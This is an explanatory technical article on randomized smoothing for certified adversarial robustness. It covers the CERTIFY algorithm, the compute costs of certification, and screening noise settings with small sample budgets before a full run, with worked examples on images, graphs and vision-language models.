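# Tuning noise-based defences with cheap certification runs before the full run

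## How noise-based certification works and what it costs

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. A program adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs each copy through the classifier and returns the majority answer. A theorem converts the size of the majority into a guaranteed distance that an attacker would have to move the input before the answer could change, and a larger majority gives a larger distance. Users have to choose the noise, especially its strength, and measuring even one choice properly takes many passes through the model. One way to reduce this computation is to compare the candidates on small samples and use the large sample only for the winner. Whether that works depends on how votes are converted into guarantees.

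### Certificates and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a model err. For example, a photograph altered this way looks the same to a person, but the network assigns it to another class. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) notes that nearly every undefended model has this weakness. One remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them. The only evidence that a model trained this way is robust is that certain attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points to many defences that looked sound on such evidence until someone wrote a stronger attack.

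A certificate proves that no change to a given input within a stated distance can alter the model's answer, including changes from attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover larger changes or prove that the answer is right.

The distance here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 is small for a photograph of about 50,000 pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that it lets an attacker change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

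Smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it applies to a model of any design. Other certification methods analyse the network's internals, and in 2019 none of them worked at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *LipNeXt* (2026) has since scaled one family of these methods, which limits how fast a network's output can change, to models with a billion parameters.

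### From votes to a radius

Call the original model the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f most often gives when Gaussian noise lands on the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is independent in every pixel value, and its standard deviation is the noise level, sigma (σ). A noise draw is one noisy copy of the input, passed once through f. The top-class probability, p, is the true chance that a draw yields the most common class. Cohen and colleagues proved that whenever p exceeds one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within the certified radius

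R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an input with p = 0.99 at sigma = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

This form follows from geometry. Pushing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies equally far without changing its shape, and some copies may then move out of the winning class. The proof assumes nothing about f except that the winning class holds 99% of the original cloud, so the guarantee must hold for the worst possible layout of the classes. That layout is a flat boundary at right angles to the push, with 99% of the cloud on the near side. This boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, or 1.16 at sigma = 0.5. At worst, a push of 0.5 reduces the class's share of the votes to 91%, a push of 1.0 to 63%, and a push of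 1.16 to half, where the guarantee ends.

The full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability. The short formula assumes that every vote the winner does not get goes to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues observed that this is roughly true in practice, so the simplification reduces the certified radius only slightly. They also showed that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because for any larger perturbation there is some base classifier with the same shares whose smoothed answer changes. A real network may not be that worst case, so its true safe distance may be larger than R.

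Gaussian noise suits changes measured by ℓ2 distance. Researchers use uniform noise when they measure changes by the sum of absolute differences, and related schemes protect language models against altered letters, words or tokens. The formula for the radius differs, but all these methods estimate a probability from votes.

### The CERTIFY algorithm

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, CERTIFY, works with a failure probability, alpha, which is the allowed chance of a false certificate. They set alpha to 0.001 and used 100,000 draws for the main estimate, and Voráček still described those values as standard practice in 2024. The steps are these:

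1. Make 100 noise draws and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noise draws and count how many give the candidate class. The number of draws in this step is the certification budget, n.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − alpha.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound).

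The second step uses fresh draws because reusing the first set would overestimate the share of a class that led by luck. With separate draws, a wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because the wrong class will hardly ever win a clear majority of the 100,000 votes, and CERTIFY abstains without one. A hundred draws are usually enough for the guess, since base classifiers tend to put most of their votes on one class.

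For the third step Cohen and colleagues chose the Clopper–Pearson bound, a statistical tool from 1934. Suppose k of the n draws gave the candidate class. The bound is the value of p below which a count of k or more would have a probability of no more than alpha. Any lower p would make the observed count too lucky to believe. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give the form that software uses:

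lower bound = Beta⁻¹(alpha; k, n − k + 1)

that is, the alpha quantile of a Beta distribution with those two parameters. If 99,000 of 100,000 draws agree, the bound is about 0.989, and the example input gets a radius of 1.145 where perfect knowledge of p would have given 1.163. The deduction is small here and grows as the budget shrinks. At the other end of the scale, a candidate class needs about 50,490 of the 100,000 votes to avoid an abstention.

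The bound is conservative. Voráček points out that n draws can produce only n + 1 different counts, and so only n + 1 different bounds, which makes the real failure rate lower than alpha for most values of p.

The guarantee covers one input and one run of CERTIFY. The chance is at most alpha that CERTIFY returns a class and a radius when g gives a different class somewhere within that radius. The guarantee also assumes g's exact probabilities, whereas a deployed system has to sample votes. Cohen and colleagues warn that near the edge of the radius, an attacker can bring the vote so close to even that the system keeps abstaining.

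The guarantee does not hold for a whole test set at once. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, an alpha of 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues provide a correction, which gives a lower limit of about 48% at 99.9% confidence for a score of 49% on 500 images. They judged the difference negligible and reported uncorrected scores.

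### Two scores for a noise setting

Certifying a test set produces a list of classes and radii. Comparing noise settings requires summarising each setting's list as a single number, and two metrics for this are common.

Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that CERTIFY classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. At r = 0, it is the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs and abstentions as zero. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method that directly enlarges the certified radius, and used ACR to compare models.

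Suppose a model classifies one test input correctly with radius 1.2, another correctly with radius 0.4, and a third wrongly with radius 0.9, and abstains on a fourth. Certified accuracy is then 50% at r = 0.25 and 25% at r = 0.5. The average certified radius (ACR) is (1.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.4. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, so it doesn't depend on choosing a particular r. However, large gains on easy inputs can hide losses on hard ones.

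### Why the noise level needs tuning

The radius formula multiplies everything else by sigma, so more noise would increase the radius if p stayed the same. But noise also hides the content that the base classifier relies on, which lowers p. For the example input, doubling sigma from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the radius only if p stays above 0.88. At p = 0.85, the radius would drop from 1.16 to 1.04. Other inputs would no longer have a majority class and so would lose their certificates.

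Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, at each of three noise levels and certified 500 test images with each trained network. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
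| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best noise level is 0.25 at r = 0.5, 0.50 at r = 1.0 and r = 1.5, and 1.00 from r = 2.0 upwards. A developer who wants any protection at all at a radius of 3 gives up 23 points of ordinary accuracy for it. (The summary table at the front of the paper lists 0.50 as the best level at r = 2.0. That looks like a slip. With 100,000 draws no input can get a radius above about 1.9 at this noise level, and the 19% belongs to sigma = 1.00.)

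The differences between the leading noise levels are smaller on CIFAR-10. At r = 0.25, noise levels 0.12 and 0.25 reach 60% and 61% certified accuracy. At r = 0.5, levels 0.25 and 0.50 reach 42% and 43%, and at r = 1.0, levels 0.50 and 1.00 tie at 22%. Finding the better level with a small-budget comparison would require resolving differences of about one percentage point, but choosing the worse level would reduce certified accuracy by only about that much.

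Six years of better models have not removed the trade-off. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) starts from the finding that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii. It also shows that the sigma giving the largest certified radius varies a great deal between CIFAR-10 test images. Any single noise level for a whole test set is therefore a compromise, and the best choice depends on the radius the developer cares about.

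### What a full run costs

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, the full CIFAR-10 test set takes about 42 hours for a single noise level, and 500 ImageNet images take about 15 hours. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* from the 110-second figure that all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The vote itself takes far less time. With 100 draws, the smoothed ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds to classify an image and was right on 65% of the test images at sigma = 0.25. Nearly all of the certification time goes into bounding p tightly enough to support a large radius.

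Recent timings are not much lower. Lin and colleagues ran standard smoothing with 100,000 draws on NVIDIA A100 data-centre processors and report 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image. Their CIFAR-10 network has the same 110-layer design as the one from 2019, but their ImageNet model is a transformer, ViT-B/16, instead of a ResNet-50, so the two ImageNet timings are not directly comparable. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, one CIFAR-10 image took 91.8 seconds.

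According to *LipNeXt*, smoothing requires so much computation that most evaluations have certified subsets of at most 1,000 test images. *Position* (2025), which argues that certificates do not yet amount to security, adds that time and GPU memory together limit how large a model anyone can certify.

The share of tuning compute that goes to certification depends on where the base classifier comes from. Cohen and colleagues trained a new network for every noise level. Each ImageNet training run took about three days on four GPUs, or nearly 300 GPU-hours, while certifying 500 images took 15 GPU-hours, so a shorter certification run would have saved them little. Nor could they have skipped the noisy training without losing accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that at sigma = 0.5, a smoothed CIFAR-10 network classified 63.4% of test images correctly with noisy training and 8.4% without it. Newer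 systems often avoid this training by placing a denoiser, usually a diffusion model, in front of an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues varied sigma over one fixed, pretrained model of this kind. Trying another noise level then requires no new training, so the noise draws account for almost all the compute.

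## Cheap screening followed by a full run

A developer who tests each of five candidate noise levels with the standard 100,000 draws per input uses four fifths of those draws on noise levels they won't use. Comparing the candidates with a small number of draws first avoids most of that waste.

### The two stages

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate noise settings, for example five values of sigma, and decide which score will pick the winner.
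2. Run CERTIFY for every candidate on the same inputs with a small budget, such as 1,000 draws per input. This is the screening run.
3. Choose the candidate with the best score.
4. Fix that setting, along with the budget and alpha for the last step.
5. Run CERTIFY again for the chosen setting with the large budget, such as 100,000 draws per input, all of them new. This is the full run, and only its certificates go into the results.

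Choosing all settings before the full run keeps the guarantee valid. A developer who tried several draw counts or values of alpha, and reported whichever gave the largest radii, would produce false certificates more often than alpha allows. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* about alpha and both of CERTIFY's draw counts.

The full run needs new draws because the chosen setting may have scored best in screening partly through luck. CERTIFY draws new samples after guessing the class for the same reason. The screening draws amount to 1% of the full budget, so leaving them out loses very little data.

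The sigma that wins the screening applies to every input, even though the best level varies greatly between images, because the radius formula assumes that an input and its altered version get the same noise. If sigma depends on the input, an attacker who changes the input may also change the noise. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) examines one scheme of this kind and finds that a 3% difference between the noise levels at two inputs can make it impossible to certify one against the other on ImageNet. The same is true for many CIFAR-10 images.

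Choosing sigma separately for each image is also harder with little compute. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tuned sigma for each CIFAR-10 image with 100 optimisation steps, which took 200 passes through the model. A grid search with the same total compute, using between one and ten draws per noise level, did far worse. Ten draws reveal little about a single image, because the vote is unanimous 90% of the time if p is 0.99 and still 60% of the time if p is 0.95. When a developer chooses one sigma for 500 images, much of this random error averages out.

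CERTIFY itself takes a small sample followed by a large one, which is easy to confuse with this procedure. It uses the first 100 draws to guess the top class for one input under a noise setting already chosen, not to tune that setting. Both the screening run and the full run include this guess. With five candidate settings, an input therefore gets 100 + 1,000 draws for each candidate during screening, then 100 + 100,000 draws for the selected one in the full run. Some methods use more rounds within certification. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) describes three rounds with the same noise distribution, one to propose a class, one to test whether to abstain and one to estimate the quantities in the certificate.

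A certificate from the screening run is as trustworthy as one from the full run, because the chance that it is wrong is at most alpha in both cases. The small budget only makes it more conservative. For the earlier example input, with p = 0.99 at sigma = 0.5, the full budget gave a radius of 1.145. If 990 of 1,000 draws agree, the lower bound on p drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99. A developer who stopped after screening could honestly report that radius. However, screening may rank the candidates wrongly, because the small budget may reduce one candidate's radius more than another's.

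### Three ways to make a run cheap

Cutting the number of draws per input reduces computation almost in proportion. It also shrinks every certified radius, and some inputs with a narrow majority lose their certificates altogether. The radius ceiling, which is the largest radius a unanimous vote can support, drops from 3.81 sigma at 100,000 draws to 2.46 sigma at 1,000.

*General Lipschitz* (2023), which certifies models against image transformations, uses only 1,000 draws for its final results. The paper's reason is that 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 draws give nearly the same certificates unless the top-class probability p is between 0.98 and 1. This overstates the similarity for Gaussian noise, where an input with p = 0.8 gets a radius of about 0.83 sigma from 100,000 draws but 0.70 sigma from 1,000, which is about 16% smaller.

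Certifying fewer inputs doesn't change the individual certificates, but it makes the overall score less precise. For a certified accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 500 images and 5 points with 100. If every candidate is tested on the same images, part of this error cancels in the comparison, because an image that is hard at one noise level is often hard at the next. To save running time, Scholten and colleagues used the same 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images throughout their image experiments.

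Loosening alpha makes the bound on p less strict, so a given radius needs fewer draws. It saves computation only if the number of draws is then reduced. Raising alpha from 0.001 to 0.01 lets a unanimous vote support the same radius with a third fewer draws. For the example input, with 990 of 1,000 votes, the radius rises from 0.99 to 1.03, which recovers about a quarter of the radius lost by using fewer draws. The looser alpha also permits ten times as many false certificates, which is harmless in a screening run whose certificates nobody reports, as long as every candidate gets the same alpha.

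The choice of alpha matters when comparing published radii. Cohen and colleagues used 0.001, while most of the graph research described below uses 0.01.

### What screening saves

Suppose a developer wants to compare five noise levels on 500 ImageNet images. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues measured, a full run takes 15.3 hours per noise level. The table assumes that time is proportional to the number of draws, including the 100 used to guess the class.

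| Plan for five noise levels | Screening (hours) | Full runs (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run for all five | 0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Screen at 100 draws, full run for the best | 0.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Screen at 1,000 draws, full run for the best | 0.8 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| Screen at 10,000 draws, full run for the best | 7.7 | 15.3 | 23.0 |
| Screen at 1,000 draws, full run for the best two | 0.8 | 30.6 | 31.4 |

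Screening at 1,000 draws removes 79% of the cost. Almost everything that remains is the winner's full run, which no screening budget can reduce. In general, with K candidates, the two-stage procedure costs about this share of running everything in full:

1/K + (screening budget ÷ full budget)

With five candidates, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 0.01. Cutting the screening draws from 1,000 to 100 saves about 40 minutes out of 16 hours but makes the comparison much cruder. Raising them to 10,000 adds seven hours, and the total is still less than a third of the original. So a developer with only a few candidates has little reason to keep the number of screening draws low.

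Screening takes up a larger share of the total time as the list of settings grows. Screening 100 settings at 1,000 draws takes about 17 hours, slightly more than the full run. Screening them at 10,000 draws takes 154 hours.

These figures leave out training. If each noise level needs its own ImageNet network, at nearly 300 GPU-hours each, training five networks takes about 1,440 GPU-hours. Screening then cuts the total by 4%, from roughly 1,516 GPU-hours to 1,456. Training fewer networks would save more compute.

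Screening saves the most time when a pretrained denoiser in front of the classifier makes retraining unnecessary. A diffusion model suits this role because it is trained to remove noise at many levels and takes the level as an input, so changing sigma means changing one number. The denoiser also makes each draw take more compute, since every noisy copy passes through two models, so screening saves more hours.

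As a middle course, a developer can train one network with noise and certify it at several nearby noise settings. The guarantee still holds, because it depends only on the noise used during certification. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) tuned the training noise like any other setting, and got better results on graphs when they masked less during training than during certification. But a network certified with much stronger noise than it was trained on may misclassify most of its inputs.

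### Noise with several parameters

Gaussian noise has one parameter to tune, so five candidate values may be enough. Other kinds of noise have two to four parameters, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added parameter.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020), for example, certifies graph neural networks, which classify each node in a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. In Cora-ML, one of the paper's datasets, the nodes are 2,810 scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which of 2,879 words occur in each abstract. An attacker can add or delete edges or words, so the defence adds and deletes some at random.

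Earlier methods used the same probability for additions and deletions. This fails on sparse data, where nearly all possible edges are absent. Flipping each possible edge in Cora-ML with a probability of 0.01 would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, to a graph whose nodes have six on average. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used a very low probability for additions and a high one for deletions. The table shows the average number of word deletions or additions they could certify a node against.

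| Probability of adding | Probability of deleting | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 12.65 | 4.94 |

The choice of noise changes the result for deletions by a factor of six. Raising the deletion probability from 0.6 to 0.8 also improved protection against additions, so the two parameters interact, and a developer can't expect to find the best pair by tuning them one at a time. Protecting edges and features together takes four probabilities, and testing ten values of each would mean 10,000 combinations.

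Bojchevski and colleagues used a million draws for their graph certificates and 100,000, the usual number for images, for their image datasets. In later work on message interception, a million draws on Cora-ML took up to 25 minutes. At that rate, full runs for 100 settings would take about 42 hours. Screening them at 10,000 draws and running only the best setting at a million would take about 50 minutes, if the networks are already trained. Certifying fewer nodes would save almost no time, because one pass through the model classifies every node in the graph.

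Hierarchical smoothing defends against attackers who can change only a few pixels of an image or a few nodes of a graph. It adds another kind of parameter, the entity-selection probability s. For each noise draw, the program selects each pixel with probability s and adds noise only to the selected pixels. Raising s, like raising sigma, strengthens protection but lowers accuracy.

The certificate has to allow for draws in which an altered pixel got no noise, because the attacker's change is then fully visible to the model. If the attacker changes m pixels, all of them get noise with probability s^m. Scholten and colleagues write the remainder as Δ = 1 − s^m and assume that the attacker controls every vote in that share. The certified radius becomes

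R = σ · [Φ⁻¹((p − Δ) / (1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − Δ)))]

One of the values of s found to work well on CIFAR-10 is 0.85. With that value and three altered pixels, Δ is 0.386, so the top-class probability p must exceed 0.886 to give any guarantee, compared with 0.5 for plain Gaussian smoothing. At p = 0.99, the radius is 1.24 sigma.

This formula makes the certificate more sensitive to a small number of samples. With 990 of 1,000 votes, the bound on p is again about 0.976. The hierarchical radius drops by 30%, from 1.24 to 0.87 sigma, while the plain Gaussian radius drops by 15%. A screening run that compares values of s can therefore put lower values at a greater disadvantage than the full run would.

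Scholten and colleagues explored the settings exhaustively on CIFAR-10. They trained a network for each of 1,000 combinations of sigma and s and certified it on 1,000 images, with 10,000 draws per image and an alpha of 0.01. Each combination took 9.9 hours on average, including training, or 9,900 hours in total on a single graphics card.

Limiting certification to 10,000 draws mattered even though every combination needed training. If a training step takes as much computation as three ordinary passes through the network, certification took about 15% of the total computation and would have taken more than 60% with 100,000 draws. Scholten and colleagues ran this search to map every good trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They note that a practical user would need far fewer experiments, and they leave the efficient search for good parameters to other research.

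Message-interception smoothing protects graph networks against an attacker who controls whole nodes and can rewrite all their features. In these networks, each node receives messages from its neighbours. The defence randomly deletes some edges and masks the features of some nodes, so that most of the attacker's messages do not arrive. Each kind of noise has one probability for training and another for certification, so there are four probabilities to tune. For each design they compared, Scholten and colleagues chose 1,000 random combinations of these probabilities and certified them with 3,000 draws.

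The small budget is much less of a compromise here. A defence that only masks nodes can certify a prediction against m hostile nodes only if the masking probability raised to the power m exceeds one half. At a masking probability of 0.85, the result is 0.52 for four nodes and 0.44 for five, so it can certify against at most four, regardless of the votes. The same rule eliminates every masking probability of 0.5 or less before any sampling.

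Certifying against four nodes requires the winning class to lead the runner-up by about 96 percentage points. At an alpha of 0.01, 100 draws can't establish that lead even if the vote is unanimous, but 2,000 draws can. Scholten and colleagues saw no further gain beyond 2,000 draws, which took 17 seconds. They suspect the plateau comes early because the certified radius has a fixed limit, whereas a Gaussian radius keeps growing as the vote approaches unanimity. With this kind of noise, a screening run of 2,000 draws gives nearly the final certificates, so a second stage adds little.

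### How well the practice is documented

Published support for the two-stage procedure is indirect. Bojchevski and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy graphs to measure accuracy across a grid of flip probabilities, and a million to compute certificates. They advise raising the probabilities as far as possible while keeping the smoothed model about as accurate as the original. But the smaller run measured only accuracy, so they could not use it to rank the settings by their certificates.

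*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the same sequence as steps 3 to 5 above, but to choose lambda, an adjustable number in its formula for the bound, while the noise stays fixed. The program tries a range of lambda values on a first sample, keeps the one that gives the best bound, and then draws a second sample to compute a rigorous bound with that value.

Scholten and colleagues give the most direct support for using small numbers of draws in comparisons. They found that 10,000 draws at an alpha of 0.01 were enough to compare hierarchical smoothing with its rivals. They checked this on graph networks for Cora-ML and used the same number of draws for images. However, they were comparing different methods, and the gaps between methods may be wider than those between neighbouring settings of one method, so tuning may need more draws. They also used the 10,000-draw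 certificates as their final results rather than as a screen before a larger run.

None of these papers ranks noise settings by small-budget certificates and then reports a large-budget run for the top-ranked one. They show that researchers find small budgets good enough for particular comparisons, but they don't measure how often a small-budget comparison picks the wrong setting.

### Language and vision-language models

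A noise draw takes about a millisecond for an image classifier, but a model that writes text must generate a complete answer for each draw. If an answer takes one second, 100,000 draws take 28 hours for a single input, and 1,000 draws take 17 minutes. Screening makes the search practical, but the full run may still take too long.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. Written answers have no fixed list of classes to vote on, and two answers with the same meaning rarely use the same words, so a second model, the oracle, sorts the answers. It can label each one harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted actions, or group it with earlier answers that have the same meaning. The program adds Gaussian noise to the image but not the prompt, then counts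 the votes as usual. The certificate therefore covers only changes to the image.

Because the oracle makes mistakes, Seferis and colleagues correct the lower bound q on the observed share. For two classes and an oracle that errs with probability e in either direction, the corrected bound is (q − e) / (1 − 2e). They also prove that a developer who doesn't know e can safely use q itself, as long as q exceeds one half and e is below one half.

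Both results require the oracle to make the two kinds of error equally often. If it accepts 10% of harmful answers as harmless but never rejects a harmless one, a model whose answers are harmless 48% of the time will appear harmless in 53.2% of draws. At 100,000 draws, that is enough to certify a harmless majority that doesn't exist. More draws can't correct this error, so a developer should measure the oracle's two error rates separately before making a large number of draws.

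Seferis and colleagues argue that smoothing needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer draws than usual, or 100 to 1,000 instead of 100,000, with minimal loss of radius and accuracy. Their argument is least convincing for inputs on which the model almost always responds the same way, such as a harmful request that it refuses in every draw. For those inputs, the number of draws limits the radius to 1.50 sigma at 100 draws, 2.46 sigma at 1,000 and 3.81 sigma at 100,000. This limit also makes the comparison of noise levels unreliable. If the model refuses in every draw at all the candidate levels, each radius is the same multiple of sigma, so the largest sigma gives the largest radius, even though the full run might show that the model sometimes complies at that level.

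If there is no full run, the small run's certificates are the final results. Picking the best of five settings after seeing the votes gives each input five chances of a false certificate, so the failure probability can reach five times alpha. A developer can restore the original level by dividing alpha by five, from 0.001 to 0.0002, but a unanimous vote then needs about 23% more draws to support the same radius. Alternatively, the developer can choose the setting on one group of inputs and report certificates only for another, which leaves alpha unchanged.

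The 100 draws that CERTIFY uses to guess the class add only 0.1% to a run of 100,000 draws, but 10% to a run of 1,000. The version that Seferis and colleagues present uses the same draws to find the majority class and to bound its share. With two classes, reusing the draws at most doubles the chance of a false certificate, so halving alpha makes up for it.

Noise on the text itself might replace characters or mask words, and the noise parameter would be the share of the text affected. Seferis and colleagues leave noise on the prompt to future work. They describe most current defences of generative models as empirical and report only limited early work on certificates against simple attacks such as swapping characters.

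## How certificates shrink with fewer noise draws

Using fewer noise draws shrinks certificates in two ways. It lowers the radius ceiling, the largest radius CERTIFY can return, because even a unanimous vote gives a weaker lower bound on the top-class probability p. When the vote is split, CERTIFY also has to allow for sampling error, and this allowance, called the estimation margin, grows as the number of draws falls.

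### The radius ceiling

Suppose all n draws give the same class. CERTIFY can't conclude that p is 1, because a class with p slightly below 1 would often win every vote too. Its chance of doing so is p^n. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which this chance equals alpha, which gives

lower bound = alpha^(1/n)

Cohen and colleagues put this bound into the radius formula to find the largest radius that n draws can certify:

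radius ceiling = σ · Φ⁻¹(alpha^(1/n))

At an alpha of 0.001, the bound falls short of 1 by about 6.9/n.

| Draws | Lower bound on p | Radius ceiling | Ceiling at sigma = 0.25 | Ceiling at sigma = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50 sigma | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 sigma | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 sigma | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 sigma | 0.95 | 1.91 |

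Each tenfold increase in draws raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before, first by 0.96 sigma, then 0.74, then 0.61. Certifying a radius of one sigma takes 40 unanimous draws, two sigma about 300, three sigma about 5,100, four sigma about 218,000 and five sigma 24 million. Cohen and colleagues give "≈ 10^5" draws for four sigma, which is right only as an order of magnitude.

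In their ImageNet results, certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling, because no image can have a certificate beyond it, however robust the model is. At sigma = 0.25, their network certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with 100,000 draws, but it would certify none with 100 draws.

The ceiling matters most for inputs on which the model almost always gives the same answer. An input with p = 0.999 has a true radius, the one we would certify if we knew p exactly, of 3.09 sigma. In 90% of runs with 100 draws, all the draws give the same answer, and the certificate is then 1.50 sigma, less than half the true radius. Such inputs are common. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, estimated p for test images with 100,000 draws each and found that most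 of the values were close to 1 for every model they checked.

### The estimation margin

When some draws disagree, the lower bound sits below the observed vote share by roughly

margin = z_alpha · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error of the vote share. The multiplier z_alpha is the number of standard errors needed for the chosen confidence, and it is 3.09 when alpha is 0.001. Using a hundredth of the draws makes the margin ten times wider. Alpha has less influence, since raising it to 0.01 only lowers the multiplier to 2.33. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to alpha.

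The table gives radii for three values of p, all in multiples of sigma. The exact radius comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound for a vote share equal to p, such as 90 of 100 votes for p = 0.9.

| p | True radius | Draws | Margin | p minus margin | Approximate radius | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.151 | 0.449 | none | none |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.585 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
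| 0.90 | 1.28 | 100 | 0.093 | 0.807 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.891 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.959 | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.987 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

At p = 0.6, the input usually loses its certificate with 100 draws. To avoid an abstention, it needs at least 66 of 100 votes, which it gets in only about 13% of runs. The share of votes it needs drops to 55% with 1,000 draws and 51.6% with 10,000. Inputs that lose their certificates this way had small radii, so losing them barely affects the average certified radius and mainly lowers certified accuracy at small radii.

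Cohen and colleagues measured a similar effect with PREDICT, their faster algorithm, which returns a class without a radius and abstains unless that class is clearly ahead of the runner-up. On ImageNet at sigma = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most abstentions at 100 draws were on images the smoothed model would have got wrong anyway, so accuracy was only four percentage points lower than with 10,000 draws. CERTIFY probably loses more, because it needs a majority, not just a lead.

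In the row for p = 0.99 and 100 draws, the approximate margin gives a radius of 1.74 sigma, but 100 draws can certify at most 1.50 sigma. The approximation fails because it treats the vote count as normally distributed, which is reasonable only if a fair number of draws disagree. Here the expected number is one. According to Voráček, the uncertainty in p shrinks as 1/√n while n·p·(1 − p) is large, and as 1/n once that product is around one.

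The ceiling and the margin therefore both come from the same Clopper–Pearson bound. Near p = 1, the bound is only slightly below the true p, but Φ⁻¹ is so steep there that this small gap reduces the radius a lot.

### Formulas for the average loss

Seferis and colleagues turned the margin into a prediction for a whole test set. For one input, the expected radius is approximately

R(n) ≈ σ · Φ⁻¹(p − z_alpha · √(p(1 − p)/n))

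Φ⁻¹ has no simple closed form, so they replaced it with an approximation from 1982, [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135] / 0.1975. They then kept only the first-order effect of the margin. The share of the true radius that n draws can certify becomes 1 − c(p) · z_alpha/√n, where c(p) depends only on p. They treat c(p) as a constant for p between 0.8 and 1, so the same expression holds for the average over the test set:

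average radius with n draws ÷ average radius with unlimited draws ≈ 1 − Θ · z_alpha/√n

Θ is 1.64 if every input has p of at least 0.8, and 2 if p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Seferis and colleagues expect real models to fall between these cases. The derivation also assumes that there are at least 30 draws and that p is not too close to 1.

At an alpha of 0.001 and Θ = 1.64, the formula predicts that 100 draws certify 49% of the average radius that unlimited draws would, 1,000 draws 84%, 10,000 draws 95% and 100,000 draws 98%. With Θ = 2, the first two figures drop to 38% and 80%. Going from 100,000 draws to 1,000 should reduce the average radius by about 15%, while going from 10,000 to 100 should reduce it by about half. The "100×" cut in the paper's title therefore causes a small loss only when the starting number of draws is large.

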